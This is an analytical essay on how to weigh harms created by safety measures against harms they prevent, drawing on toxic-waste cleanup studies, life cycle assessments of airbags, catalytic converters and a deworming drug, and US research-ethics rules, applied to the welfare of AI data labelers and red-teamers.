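Some of the clearest figures on harm caused by safety measures come from toxic waste cleanup. The US federal Superfund program cleans up the country's worst toxic waste sites, mainly to protect people nearby and the environment. The work involves trucks, excavators and other heavy equipment, and it sometimes kills workers.

Hoskin, Leigh and Planek (1994), in *Estimated Risk of Occupational Fatalities Associated with Hazardous Waste Site Remediation*, compared three ways of dealing with a site: excavating the waste and taking it to a landfill, covering it with a cap, or capping it and building an underground barrier called a slurry wall around it. They used employment and death records from 11 states to calculate death rates for 17 occupations, then multiplied those rates by the years of work each method required. The chance of at least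 one worker dying was 0.149 for excavation, 0.012 for a cap, and 0.014 for a cap with a slurry wall.

These probabilities come from the Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare, independent events occur. If the expected number of deaths is λ, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^−λ. A chance of 0.149 therefore corresponds to about 0.16 expected deaths, and a chance of 0.012 to about 0.012. Excavation would kill roughly 13 times as many workers as a cap, averaged over many sites. Truck drivers and laborers, the two occupations with the highest death rates, worked most of the hours in all three methods.

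The comparison does not show that a cap is better overall. A cap leaves the waste in the ground, so somebody has to maintain the cover, and Hoskin and colleagues did not estimate how much each method would help residents. But when two methods protect residents about equally well, it could be reasonable to choose the one that is safer for workers. A developer deciding between human labels and labels from a model faces the same kind of choice.

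*Life Years Lost at Hazardous Waste Sites* (Cohen, Beck and Rudel, 1997) compares the risks to workers and residents in years of potential life lost, a measure that gives more weight to the death of a younger person. Its hypothetical site had 5,000 people living nearby and needed 500 workers to clean it up. The residents lost 1.3 years in total to cancer caused by the site, while the workers lost 5.7 years to fatal accidents. Even if the cleanup removed the residents' entire risk, the workers would lose more than four times as many years of life as the residents gained.

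Dividing these totals by the loss per event shows where the difference comes from.

| | Workers | Residents |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 500 | 5,000 |
| Total years of life lost | 5.7 | 1.3 |
| Average years lost per event | 38.1 per fatal accident | 8.8 per cancer case |
| Expected number of events | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Expected number of deaths | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Average loss per person | about 4 days | about 2 hours |

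The expected numbers of fatal accidents and cancer cases are almost equal, so most of the difference comes from age. Accidents tend to kill workers fairly young, and cancer usually comes late in life. But Cohen and colleagues also assumed that only 60% of the cancer cases would be fatal. On that assumption, each cancer death takes about 14.7 years of life, and each fatal accident takes 2.6 times as many. The remaining factor of 1.7 comes from the larger number of deaths among workers.

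Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that several of their assumptions are uncertain, and that workers may accept their risk more voluntarily than residents do. They conclude only that the two losses can be of similar size, and that managers should consider workers when choosing how to clean up a site. That is a sensible conclusion from one hypothetical case. Their measure also counts only harm from death, so it would assign no loss to a labeler who had PTSD for ten years. The disability-adjusted life year (DALY) would include this loss because it counts years lived with illness.

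### Injuries throughout the supply chain

The cleanup studies cover workers on the site but not the people who mined the coal or made the steel for the excavators. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (1994), in *The Fatality and Injury Costs of Expenditures*, tried to include everyone whose work a safety measure pays for. They wanted regulators to use risk-risk analysis, which compares the risks a measure reduces with those it creates.

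An industry's own injury record is a poor guide to the workplace risk created by buying its products. Some of its injuries occur while it makes things for other industries, and some of the injuries involved in making its products occur at its suppliers. Viscusi and Zeckhauser therefore used input-output analysis, an economic method that traces how much each industry buys from every other.

1. Let y be a list of what each industry sells to final buyers, and let X be a table showing how much every industry must produce, directly and indirectly, for each dollar of those sales. Then z = Xy gives each industry's total production.
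2. If industry i has cᵢ injuries, its injury rate per dollar of production is rᵢ = cᵢ/zᵢ.
3. Multiplying the list of rates by the table, r′X, gives the number of injuries throughout the supply chain for each dollar of final sales. Multiplying that by an industry's final sales gives its allocated injuries.

Suppose that selling $1 million of pollution-control equipment requires $1.1 million of production by equipment makers, because they also buy from each other, and $300,000 of production by steelmakers. If equipment makers have 0.5 injuries per $1 million of production and steelmakers have 1, the sale causes 0.55 + 0.30 = 0.85 injuries. Applying the equipment makers' injury rate to the $1 million sale would give only 0.5.

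The difference was sometimes much larger in the real data. Suppliers had ten times as many of the injuries allocated to petroleum and coal products as the refining industry itself did. Finance, insurance and real estate accounted for 194 deaths a year, 143 of them in other industries.

Viscusi and Zeckhauser then valued each death at $5 million and each injury that caused at least one missed day of work at $50,000. They estimated that the harm to workers was generally 3–4% of spending. In their results for eight broad sectors, it ranges from 0.7% for finance, insurance and real estate to 4.1% for construction, with an overall average of 2.7%. Nonfatal injuries account for nearly nine tenths of this harm.

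These percentages are small, but the harms they represent can outweigh the benefit of a very inefficient measure. At 4.1%, $121 million of construction causes about $5 million of harm to workers, which is the value assigned to saving one life. A construction project that costs more than $121 million per life saved therefore does more harm than good, even ignoring the money spent. The White House budget office had failed to stop any risk regulation that cost less than $100 million per life saved, so some rules may have come close to this threshold.

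One proposal they cite would probably have gone beyond that point. The cleanup of a toxic waste dump in New Hampshire was mostly complete when one private party went to court over the $9.3 million cost of the last step, burning the remaining soil. The site was already clean enough for children to eat small amounts of dirt there on 70 days a year. Burning the soil would raise that to 245 days, but the dump was in a swamp where no children played. At the average injury rate for construction, $9.3 million of work would cause about six injuries serious enough to keep someone off work for at least a day.

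Viscusi and Zeckhauser also give an example in which counting the harm makes less difference. A program spends $2 billion and saves 100 lives, but the spending causes ten deaths. The net saving is 90 lives, and the cost per life saved rises from $20 million to $22.2 million. The paper gives the death rate as one per $20 million of spending, but ten deaths from $2 billion is one per $200 million. Even that rate is far higher than the rate for any sector in their data. Construction had one death per $689 million, so $2 billion of construction would cause about three deaths.

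More basically, these figures overstate the added harm. If the government did not spend $1 million on a cleanup, somebody would probably spend it on something else, which would injure workers too. Construction causes about $41,000 of harm per $1 million spent, compared with about $27,000 for average spending, so moving the money to construction adds only about $14,000. This objection is weaker for labeling descriptions of abuse, because few of the other jobs open to a labeler would involve reading about child rape all day.

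The data are also old, with injury figures from 1990, deaths from the early 1980s and purchasing tables from 1987. American workplaces have become much safer since then, so the average share is probably lower today. Viscusi and Zeckhauser left out pollution because they had no suitable figures for it, and they warn that official records miss many work-related illnesses.

For labelers, the reliance on industry averages is a bigger problem than the age of the data. Business services, the closest category, had one injury per $4.5 million of sales. The estimate for a $500,000 labeling contract would therefore be 0.11 injuries, whether the labelers were sorting pictures of fruit or descriptions of torture. The method is useful for harm spread through a long supply chain, such as injuries from making chips and generating electricity, but an assessor would have to measure labelers' illnesses directly.

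### Whether wages already cover the harm

An economist might object that counting workers' injuries separately counts them twice. If workers know a job is dangerous, they will demand higher pay and the employer will pass this on in its price, so the cost of the cleanup already includes compensation for the risk. On this view, a filter's budget would also include compensation for the labelers' distress.

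Viscusi and Zeckhauser accept that this can happen and give three reasons why wages may still understate the harm.

- Workers may misjudge the risk. They tend to underestimate high risks and overestimate low ones, so the most dangerous jobs pay too little extra.
- Other people bear some of the costs. Insurance pools and taxpayers pay for much of an injured worker's treatment and support, so neither the worker nor the employer has to take the full cost into account.
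- The public cares about workers' health for its own sake. It may care more about whether a coal miner is healthy than about how much he earns, and the wage does not reflect that concern.

One proposal is to count the injuries and subtract the compensation already included in the budget. In the $2 billion program, workers receive $5 million in extra pay for each of the 10 expected deaths, or $50 million altogether. Subtracting that leaves $1.95 billion as the cost of saving a net 90 lives, or $21.7 million each. Ignoring the workers' deaths gives $20 million per life, and counting them without subtracting the compensation gives $22.2 million. Double counting is an error, but correcting it here lowers the cost per life by only about 2.5%.

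These reasons apply especially to labelers like those in Nairobi. People cannot demand extra pay for a danger they don't know about, and one worker suing over Meta's glasses says his job description did not mention the sexual material he had to label. Families and public clinics may have to pay for treatment after a contract ends. Any extra pay would also be small. A premium of 50 cents an hour over three months of nine-hour shifts would come to about $300, which would not compensate someone for lasting PTSD. The objection is stronger for a well-paid red-teamer who chose the work after a full explanation and has good health insurance. Even then, whether agreeing to a risk for pay excuses the harm remains a moral question.

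Viscusi and Zeckhauser still think governments should regulate injuries where they occur. If the rules there are too weak, the product costs less than it should and buyers use too much of it. They suggest taxing final products to reflect the risks of making their inputs. An AI developer that buys cheap labels from a poorly regulated office would then pay closer to their full cost. The tax would help the labelers only if it led to safer work or paid for their treatment.

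## Life cycle assessment: comparing harm caused with harm prevented

Viscusi and Zeckhauser traced spending through the supply chain to estimate how many workers a safety measure injures. Life cycle assessment (LCA) instead tracks materials and energy, from the mine to the landfill. Companies mostly use it to measure environmental damage, and published estimates of AI models' environmental footprints use versions of it. Researchers in Sweden and Belgium have also used it to ask whether making a protective product does more harm than the product prevents.

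### The steps of an assessment

In their master's thesis, *Social LCA case study of Autoliv's driver airbag system* (2011), Tong and Wang assessed an airbag from Autoliv, a large maker of car safety equipment. The thesis provides an example of each step.

1. The goal states the question and who needs the answer. Tong and Wang wanted to know, for Autoliv's managers and for other researchers, whether the airbag saves more years of life than its production costs.
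2. The functional unit is the quantity that every figure refers to, in this case one driver's airbag with its crash sensor and electronic control unit.
3. The system boundary determines which activities count. Theirs took in mining, the production of parts in more than ten countries, and the years the airbag spends in a car.
4. The inventory lists what goes into each activity and what comes out, such as grams of copper, kilowatt-hours of electricity and emissions of lead.
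5. Impact assessment converts the inventory into harm. For copper, the assessor multiplies the amount in the airbag by the number of deaths per kilogram mined.
6. In the interpretation, the assessor works out what the result means and how much it depends on the assumptions.

### Sharing out blame or predicting change

Two assessors can follow these steps correctly and still disagree, because they may be answering different questions. An attributional assessment estimates what share of the world's environmental burdens belongs to a product, while a consequential assessment estimates how making and using the product changes those burdens (Ekvall, 2020, *Attributional and consequential life cycle assessment*). *Market information in life cycle assessment*, a guide from Denmark's environment agency, phrases the attributional question as "Who shall we blame for the way things are?" and the consequential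 question as "What will happen if we do or don't do this?"

The questions require different data. Suppose a grid gets 80% of its electricity from wind and 20% from gas, and gas emits 0.4 kg of carbon dioxide per kWh. The grid's average is 0.08 kg per kWh, so an attributional assessor would assign 8 tonnes to a training run that uses 100,000 kWh. But if the wind farms already produce all they can, gas has to meet any extra demand, and the run adds 40 tonnes.

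The two kinds of assessment also differ when one activity serves several products. An attributional assessor divides the harm among them. A consequential assessor ideally widens the boundary to include everything the decision would change, instead of dividing the harm. As an example of division, Arvidsson, Hildenbrand and colleagues (2016), in *A method for human health impact assessment in social LCA*, describe a study of gold rings that attributed all 5.4 million estimated deaths from the war in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and its aftermath to the country's minerals. Gold's share, by market value, was about 7%. On that basis, a ring containing 4 g of Congolese gold accounts for the loss of 0.4 years of healthy life, compared with 0.0001 years for a ring of Swedish gold. Choosing Swedish gold would not necessarily prevent that loss, because the Congolese mine could sell to someone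 else and the war had other causes.

A developer deciding whether to commission a filter needs a consequential estimate. Such an estimate is also the right way to address the objection that cleanup workers would otherwise have been injured on another project. Attribution is more useful after the fact, for example to divide the cost of treating sick labelers among the companies that bought their work.

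### Adding workers

A purely environmental assessment can count the fumes from a mine and leave out a miner who dies in a rockfall. Social life cycle assessment adds effects on workers, neighbors and consumers. The UN Environment Programme's *Guidelines for Social Life Cycle Assessment of Products and Organisations 2020* (2020) gives child labor in cotton fields and unpaid factory wages as examples of what it should cover. The method has had an international standard, ISO 14075, since October 2024 (ISO, 2024). According to *Finally, an international standard on social life cycle assessment* (Petti, D'Eusanio and Tragnone, 2025), the standard adapts the framework of the environmental standards and separates the assessment of social impact from the assessment of social performance.

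Tong and Wang explain a similar distinction. An assessor can trace causes to their effects, such as a toxic emission to illness, or score a company's conduct against a benchmark such as a minimum wage. They chose to trace effects. Under the UN guidelines of the time, a social assessment was supposed to suggest improvements without concluding whether anyone should make the product. Tong and Wang went further and judged whether the airbag was justified, so they had to include its benefits.

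They therefore needed a unit that covered deaths and injuries, both caused and prevented, and they used the DALY. Arvidsson and colleagues give the formulas:

DALY = YLL + YLD

YLL = life expectancy − age at death

YLD = w × D

YLL stands for years of life lost and YLD for years of life disabled. The severity w runs from 0 for full health to 1 for complete disability, and D is the duration in years. A year counts the same at any age.

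In the airbag thesis, a driver who dies at 42.8, with a life expectancy of 70, loses 27.2 years of life. A spinal cord injury with a severity of 0.725 that lasts 36 years amounts to 26.1 DALYs, almost as much as the death. A miner's sprain, with a severity of about 0.27 for 0.14 years, amounts to 0.037 DALYs, or about two weeks of healthy life.

### The airbag

The thesis led to a journal article, *Does the Production of an Airbag Injure more People* (Baumann, Arvidsson and colleagues, 2013). The title reflects a worry in the project's conference abstract, *Life Cycle Assessment on Life and Death* (2011), that perhaps an airbag "just exports the casualties to other parts of the world".

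Producing each airbag system caused about 0.00008 DALYs, or 42 minutes of healthy life lost. The airbag avoided about 0.01 DALYs, or about three and a half days.

Tong and Wang based their estimate of the benefit on Autoliv's statement that its products save more than 25,000 lives a year. Most airbags work together with seat belts, so they had to divide the credit for those lives between the two. They used a method from Glassbrenner, a US road safety researcher, that divides the lives in proportion to how well each device works alone. Seat belts alone reduce deaths by 48% and airbags alone by 14%, so the method credits airbags with 14/62 of the lives, or 5,645. With about 70 million airbags, that is one life saved for every 12,300. The same method credits airbags with preventing 26,119 of the 250,000 severe injuries that Autoliv's products prevent each year.

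Glassbrenner offered two other methods. One gives seat belts as much credit as possible and airbags the rest, and the other does the reverse. He considered all three methods scientifically valid and the choice among them a matter of policy. For a government deciding whether to require airbags in cars whose drivers already wear belts, the method that favors belts comes closest to answering the consequential question, since it estimates what airbags add. Even if that method cut the airbag's benefit by nine tenths, the benefit would still be more than ten times the harm. The same problem of dividing credit arises with a filter when the model behind it has had safety training and would have refused many of the blocked requests anyway.

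Two other steps in the thesis inflate the benefit. Tong and Wang assumed that the airbag they studied made up 80% of Autoliv's airbag sales but credited it with all the deaths and injuries that Autoliv's airbags prevented, which raises the result by a quarter. They also had no severity figure for traffic injuries in general, so they treated every severe injury as spinal cord damage. That assumption accounts for about four fifths of the benefit. Even with no credit for preventing injuries, the airbag would save more than 25 times as much healthy life as its production takes away.

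On the harm side, Tong and Wang concentrated on four sources.

| Source of harm | How they estimated it | DALYs per airbag system |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity generation | Deaths per unit of electricity, by fuel and country | 0.000042 |
| Metal mining | Deaths and serious injuries per kilogram in Western Australia | 0.0000003 |
| Making the explosive that inflates the bag | Company records, with no deaths or serious injuries | 0 |
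| Toxic emissions | Standard factors for converting emissions into illness | 2.14 |

The last figure is about 180 times the airbag's benefit. Nearly all of it comes from 1.6 g of dioxin, a highly toxic pollutant, which the inventory attributes to making a screw and a resistor. Tong and Wang called this a "potential" loss because nobody knew where the dioxin would end up. They left it out of the total and concluded that the airbag was justified. Uncertainty alone is a poor reason for leaving it out, since the deaths from electricity are also statistical estimates. A better reason is that the figure is hardly credible. At 1.6 g per airbag, making 70 million airbags a year would produce more than 100 tonnes of a chemical whose tolerable daily dose is a few trillionths of a gram per kilogram of body weight.

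In the published result, toxic emissions cause about as much harm as electricity does, roughly 50,000 times less than in the thesis. Arvidsson and colleagues do not explain the change in their later summary, but they report that about 10 mg of dioxin per airbag would reverse the conclusion if burning the electronics as waste released it. The study left out waste treatment, so the main practical advice to Autoliv was to prevent such emissions.

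The choice of Western Australian data matters much less. Death rates may be far higher at mines in developing countries with weak labor laws, a concern raised in the conference abstract, but mining deaths and injuries would have to be about 30,000 times as common to cancel the benefit. The electricity figures are more important and harder to interpret. They range from 0.04 deaths per terawatt-hour for nuclear power to 278 for Chinese coal. Tong and Wang treated these as worker deaths, but rates as high as the coal figure probably include members of the public killed by air pollution.

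The study also left out climate change and most factory work. It did not separately count people hurt by the airbag itself, though its effectiveness figures may already reflect some of the deaths airbags cause. An airbag can hit someone who is too close to it at around 150 miles an hour, according to the road safety website Science Serving Society. The omitted harms would have to total more than 100 times the harms the researchers counted to change the answer.

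### The catalytic converter

A catalytic converter cleans a car's exhaust gases, using platinum and related metals. Amatayakul and Ramnäs (2001), in *Life cycle assessment of a catalytic converter for passenger cars*, found that the damage from mining and production was larger than the converter's environmental benefits. Islam (2015), in *Does a catalytic converter cause more loss of lives than it saves?*, made the same comparison for human health. He included more than the airbag researchers had. Besides toxic emissions, he counted emissions that contribute to climate change, smog and fine particles, and he counted accidents and chemical exposure in every industry for which he had data.

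Converting emissions into DALYs requires deciding how far ahead to look. Islam used a standard method that offers three sets of assumptions. The individualist set focuses on the short term and is optimistic about technology. The hierarchist set, which is the default, follows common policy practice. The egalitarian set is the most cautious and has no time limit. The table gives his results for a converter that lasts 160,000 km.

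| Perspective | Healthy life lost | Healthy life saved | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individualist | 0.6 days | about 6 days | about −5.4 days |
| Hierarchist | about 1 day | 5.5 days | about −4.5 days |
| Egalitarian | 11 days | 4.5 days | 6.5 days |

Other assumptions change these figures a little, and Arvidsson and colleagues give the full range as roughly −5 to 7 days. The converter protects health whatever the other assumptions if the assessor looks no more than 100 years ahead, but with no time limit it usually does more harm than good.

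This reversal comes almost entirely from the harm, because going from the hierarchist to the egalitarian assumptions adds ten days to the life lost and takes only one day from the life saved. Mining the platinum metals causes about 80% of the harm, and some of its effects presumably continue long after the car's exhaust would have stopped making anyone ill. The result therefore depends on how much weight to give people who will live centuries from now, which better measurements would not settle. The same question applies to carbon emissions from safety training, which can go on causing damage long after the developer has retired the model.

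A manufacturer can still improve the result under any perspective. Using more recycled platinum cuts the loss under the egalitarian perspective from 11 days to about seven. If the health benefit grows in proportion to the distance driven, a converter made this way would break even at about 250,000 km. Similarly, reusing a set of labels for several generations of filters spreads the harm of producing the labels over more protection.

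The airbag researchers used only the hierarchist assumptions and counted only toxic emissions. Their margin is much larger than the converter's, but some of it may come from the narrower scope.

### The deworming drug

Debaveye, Gonzalez Torres and colleagues (2018) found the most lopsided result, in *The public health benefit and burden of mass drug administration programs*. They studied mebendazole, which kills intestinal worms, in a program for eight million Vietnamese children. The functional unit was treating 80% of the children every six months for five years, which takes 64 million tablets.

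They estimated the benefit with a Markov model, which divides the children into groups with no, light, moderate or heavy infection and moves a fixed proportion from group to group each year. Multiplying the number of children in each group by the severity of their symptoms gives the DALYs. Treatment averted 116,587 DALYs, about two thirds of the total without treatment. To estimate the harm, they traced energy, chemicals, packaging, transport and disposal, and found 6.46 DALYs, mostly from making the active ingredient. Each tablet therefore saves about 16 hours of healthy life and causes the loss of about three seconds.

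The model plainly erred in showing that the drug increased the harm from hookworm by 13,076 DALYs, since mebendazole is known to work against hookworm to some extent. It used proportions from children in Tanzania, where hookworm was much more common, which raised moderate infections in Vietnam toward the Tanzanian level. Debaveye and colleagues kept the result for transparency. Reviews also disagree about how much mass deworming reduces anemia, one of the conditions in the model. Two of the paper's six authors worked for companies in the group that makes the drug. Even if the benefit were a thousand times smaller, though, it would still be 18 times the harm.

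The 6.46 DALYs cover harm to health from pollution and climate change, but not accidents or illness among the people who made the drug. Assessing a filter in the same way would include harm from its electricity use but omit harm to its labelers.

### Why harm and benefit need separate figures

In Islam's study, the converter prevents loss of life in Sweden, where people drive the car, and causes it mainly in South Africa and Russia. Arvidsson and colleagues call such a product a "health exporter". They argue that it can be objectionable even when its net effect is good, and that assessors should report harm and benefit separately for each group affected.

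Suppose one filter prevents 12 DALYs among users and causes 2 among labelers, while another prevents 50 and causes 40. Both have a net benefit of 10 DALYs. Anyone who sees only that number cannot tell that the second filter does 20 times as much harm to labelers, or that reducing their exposure would prevent far more harm there.

The evidence for the benefit may also be stronger or weaker than the evidence for the harm. In *Quantifying the handprint—Footprint balance into a single score* (Debaveye, De Smedt and colleagues, 2020), the deworming team calls a product's benefit its handprint and its harm its footprint. The patients who benefit live in one country, and the benefit is estimated from studies that followed people for a few years. The pollution can affect the whole world for decades or centuries, and estimates of its effects come from global models with many assumptions. Subtracting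 one from the other gives a single figure that hides this difference in the evidence.

That paper nevertheless combines health with damage to ecosystems and the use of natural resources. Debaveye and colleagues divided each effect by a worldwide total to remove the units, then multiplied it by a weight based on how important panels of people considered each kind of damage. Deworming looked worse than doing nothing when they counted only its footprint, but about 56% better when they added the health benefit, with a range of 40% to 63% depending on the assumptions. The weights caused more of the variation than the worldwide totals did.

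A single score can combine effects as different as illness and extinction. But the weights are value judgments, and they allow a gain in one area to offset a loss in another. Debaveye and colleagues themselves advise against using the score in place of assessments that keep the effects separate. For a filter, an assessor could report labelers' illness, carbon emissions and averted abuse separately, and include the weights with any combined score.

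### Consent, wrongdoing and missing data

DALYs measure how much health people lose, whatever the reason. Suppose two labelers have equally severe depression for the same length of time, but one knew what the job involved and had a real choice, while the other had answered an advertisement for call center work. Their DALYs would be the same. A third labeler who stayed healthy but never received her wages would add nothing to the total.

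A social assessment that scores conduct could record the deception and the unpaid wages. Tong and Wang note that problems such as child labor depend on how a company runs its business, so an inventory of materials will not show them. Two factories can make the same screw from the same steel while only one employs children. But to subtract a poor conduct score from a number of DALYs, someone must first decide how much lost health the misconduct is equivalent to.

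Missing data cause a different problem, because a harm with no data is usually counted as zero. Tong and Wang could not find injury rates for electricity generation, so they counted only deaths. The gold study left out violence during jewelry robberies for the same reason. An assessor studying a labeling project today would find good data on electricity but no established rate of illness among labelers, and could easily measure the harm from electricity precisely while leaving out the larger harm to labelers.

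The dioxin calculation suggests that an assessor who can't estimate a harm can still work out how large it would have to be to change the conclusion. If a filter prevents 100 DALYs and its known harms come to 5, illness among labelers would have to exceed 95 DALYs to reverse the result. A clinician may be able to say with some confidence whether that is plausible for a team of 36 people, even without knowing the true figure. The calculation doesn't help an employer decide how long labelers' shifts should be, which would still require finding out how the work affects them.

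## What research ethics review counts

Ethics review protects people who take risks for others' benefit, which makes it an obvious model for counting process harm, but it doesn't cover most labelers. A university team studying how reading abusive text affects labelers would have to submit its plan to an ethics board before interviewing anyone, while a company can usually send labelers the text without asking a board.

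In the United States, these committees are called institutional review boards, and they apply regulations known as the Common Rule. The rule binds only institutions that accept federal funds or have agreed to follow it (Kaushik, Lipton and London, 2022, *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers*). Nearly all American universities follow it regardless of who funds the research, but it does not cover research in industry (Shmueli, Fell and colleagues, 2021, *Beyond Fair Pay*). A company such as OpenAI can therefore commission labels without a board's permission, unless the work is federally funded or the company has chosen to follow the rule.

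### How a board weighs a study

A review board must check that the researchers have minimized the risks to subjects by using a sound design and avoiding unnecessary exposure. ECU's *Criteria for IRB Approval* reproduces section 46.111(a)(2) of the federal health regulations, which requires the remaining risks to be reasonable in relation to any benefits the subjects can expect and to the importance of the knowledge the study should produce. A study can pass even if it doesn't benefit its subjects, as when healthy volunteers take the first doses of a new drug.

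The board counts only risks and benefits that result from the research, not those of treatment the subjects would receive anyway. Wendler (2006), in *Three Steps to Protecting Pediatric Research Participants from Excessive Risks*, gives the example of a malaria trial in which every child receives the standard drugs, half also receive an experimental one, and the researchers take some extra blood. The board assesses the experimental drug and the extra blood, but not the standard drugs. A consequential life cycle assessment similarly counts only what a decision changes.

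A researcher could misuse this principle by arguing that a moderator who already watches violent videos all day loses little by reading violent text for a study. Wendler rejects the medical version of that argument. A sick child who has frequent blood tests may be in more danger from another one, because the blood loss adds up. The board should compare the risk the research adds with the risks an average healthy child faces in daily life. By the same reasoning, a labeler's harmful job should not set the standard for how much more harm she can take.

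Under the regulation, boards should also disregard "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy. The Justice Department's copy of the rule in the eCFR, the federal government's online code of regulations, has the same wording.

### Whether safety cases do the reverse

Roughly speaking, ethics review boards consider harms that occur during research but not harms from later use of the results, while AI safety cases do the opposite. Suppose a university pays crowdworkers to find ways of making a chatbot give instructions for poisoning someone. The review board considers the workers' distress but not the chance that a reader of the published paper will poison somebody. A safety case for the chatbot covers the risk of poisoning but not the workers' distress.

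The contrast doesn't hold for benefits, because the board looks ahead when it considers the importance of the knowledge. Knowing about a chatbot's weakness matters mainly if someone later uses the knowledge to fix it. The rule excludes long-range effects only when they are risks. A board can therefore credit the poisoning study with making future chatbots safer without counting the attacks it makes easier, which is a lopsided way to judge a study whose results help both attackers and defenders.

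SACHRP's *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022), a set of recommendations from a committee that advises the US health department, explains the exclusion by describing long-range effects as speculative and dependent on many other events. It gives the example of a study of aggression in the younger brothers of juvenile offenders. A board should consider that publishing the results could directly stigmatize these families. The board should leave out the possibility that the results might lead a government to force such families into prevention programs modeled on boot camps, because that would depend on later political decisions. On this reading, boards count some harm that occurs after a study ends.

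Requiring both documents would still not cover many labelers, because the safety case leaves out process harm and the board weighs risks only to research subjects, a category that excludes them.

### Who is a research subject

The Common Rule defines a human subject as a living person "about whom" a researcher either obtains information through interaction and then uses or analyzes it, or handles identifiable private information. A person affected by the research is therefore not a human subject unless the research involves information about them.

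Kaushik and colleagues begin with cases that clearly qualify as human subjects research. In one experiment, researchers paid one group of crowdworkers 15 cents for each question they wrote about a passage. Another group earned a further 15 cents for every question that fooled a language model. The researchers compared the two groups' questions to learn how the setup affected the workers' behavior, so the information was about the workers. In another study, people each wrote seven truths and seven plausible lies, and the researchers analyzed how deception varied with age and gender.

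In ordinary labeling, by contrast, a worker who marks the nouns in a sentence provides information about the sentence. Kaushik and colleagues argue that this worker is part of the research team, because the same task should have the same status whoever does it. Researchers often label small datasets themselves, and nobody thinks they are experimenting on themselves when they do. If providing useful information were enough to make someone a subject, every laboratory assistant would be one too, which Kaushik and colleagues consider absurd.

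Shmueli and colleagues find the line between data about the task and data about the worker less clear. Deciding whether a post is hate speech can reveal a worker's politics, and labeling emotions can reveal personality or mood. Even for a factual task, Amazon's crowdwork platform shows researchers how long each worker took. Review boards also disagree. Kaushik and colleagues note that Whittier College's board may exempt interviews about things or policies, while Loyola University's board asks only whether researchers interact with people and plan to publish the data. The same labeling project could therefore need review at Loyola but not at Whittier.

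Researchers seldom report ethics review. Shmueli and colleagues found 703 papers that used crowdworkers at three leading language-processing conferences from 2015 to 2020. Of these, 122 mentioned payment and only 14 mentioned approval or exemption by an ethics board. Some of the other researchers may have had approval without reporting it.

Kaushik and colleagues have the better reading of the rule, but the distinction it draws has little to do with a labeler's health. Suppose two university projects have people read the same descriptions of torture for the same number of hours. One uses their labels to train a filter, and the other also analyzes whether people label less accurately when they are tired. Only the second clearly has human subjects, though both could make the labelers equally ill. Asking whether research is about a person is a sensible way to decide if their private information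 needs protection, but it is a poor way to judge whether the work could injure them.

The definition also creates a loophole. One team can collect data from crowdworkers and release it with anonymous worker codes, without analyzing the workers. Another team can then use the data to study the workers' habits without contacting them. Both projects may avoid review, although a single team doing both would need it. Kaushik and colleagues cite datasets that were released and then studied this way. They would close the gap by adding the release of data to the activities that make someone a subject. They would also have boards review related projects together, since one team could split its work into two applications.

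One of their examples is close to AI red-teaming. Xu and colleagues paid crowdworkers to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies and used the conversations to train safer models. The workers may not have been research subjects, because the project was about the chatbot. But the team also classified the offensive language that people used, and someone could use the data to study which workers were most inclined to write such language, or best at it.

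Kaushik and colleagues want employment and workplace safety law to protect labelers who are not research subjects. Those laws give little help to a freelancer who labels data at home through a website and may have no employer in the legal sense.

### Bystanders and research staff

Research has harmed people outside the study. In the Tuskegee study, from 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service watched syphilis progress in 399 black men without treating them, even after an effective treatment existed. According to SACHRP, the government later compensated 22 wives, 17 children and two grandchildren who had probably caught the disease as a result.

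American regulations still contain few rules about nonparticipants. Review boards must have procedures for reporting unexpected problems that involve "risks to subjects or others", and special rules cover fetuses and newborns. Otherwise, as *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?* points out, the regulations set no specific limit on the risk a study may impose on nonparticipants and do not require their consent. The paper cites the bioethicist Holly Fernandez Lynch, who finds this hard to reconcile with the apparent moral equality of participants and nonparticipants.

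*Environmental Health Research Involving Human Subjects* reports that some writers question whether boards should consider third parties at all, because the regulations do not mention them. Others answer that researchers have a general duty to avoid causing harm. SACHRP takes the second view but wants limits, because some researchers already accuse boards of "mission creep". It recommends that boards consider a risk to third parties only if it is greater than the risks of everyday life, and that they judge it by its probability and size, whether anyone could foresee it, and how directly it follows from the research.

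On those criteria, the carbon emitted by a training run would almost never count. The harm is foreseeable, but each person's share is tiny and reaches them through a long chain of causes. A labeler's illness would be much more likely to count, since it can be serious and follows directly from the work.

Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues (2018), in *Bystander risk, social value, and ethics of human research*, encountered the problem while serving on a panel about deliberately infecting volunteers with the Zika virus, which the volunteers might have passed on to others. They proposed that funding agencies look for studies that put bystanders who cannot protect themselves at substantial risk. A small group drawn from a national list of ethicists, scientists, clinicians and patient representatives would then examine each study, according to UW Newsroom's *Clinical trials’ ethical liability*. Putting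 funders in charge would also help with labeling, because whoever pays for a dataset can withhold payment until the protections are in place.

But if labelers belong to the research team, SACHRP's advice on staff is more relevant than its advice on bystanders. The committee separates occupational risks, such as needle injuries and infections, from "experiential" risks, such as violence during research on gangs or in a war zone. The institution's safety office usually manages occupational risks, while either the board or another office may manage experiential ones. In both cases the board should at least know about the danger and consider involving whoever has the authority to deal with it.

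SACHRP does not discuss disturbing text or images. Pendse and colleagues treat harm to red-teamers as a workplace safety problem, which would put it in the same category as the needle injuries. This works for a red-teamer on a university's payroll. If the university hires a labeling firm abroad, its safety office may have no authority over the firm's shifts or counseling, in which case referring the problem there would protect nobody. The board could instead make its approval depend on terms in the labeling contract, but SACHRP is an advisory committee and cannot require the board to do so.

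### How much net risk is acceptable

A review board that counts everyone must still decide how much risk is too much. Philosophers have focused on net risk, meaning risk to participants that possible medical benefits to them do not fully offset. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Clinical Research* explains that net risk is troubling because researchers may be using participants as mere means to help future patients. It distinguishes three forms of net risk, each of which could arise in research on AI safety work.

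- Absolute net risk arises when a procedure's benefits to the participant do not justify its risks, as when someone reads abuse purely to provide data.
- Relative net risk arises when a procedure is worthwhile but a better alternative exists. A trial might give distressed labelers a counseling app when a therapist would help them more.
- Indirect net risk arises when a procedure makes something else work less well. Red-teaming could undo the progress of a participant who is having treatment for trauma.

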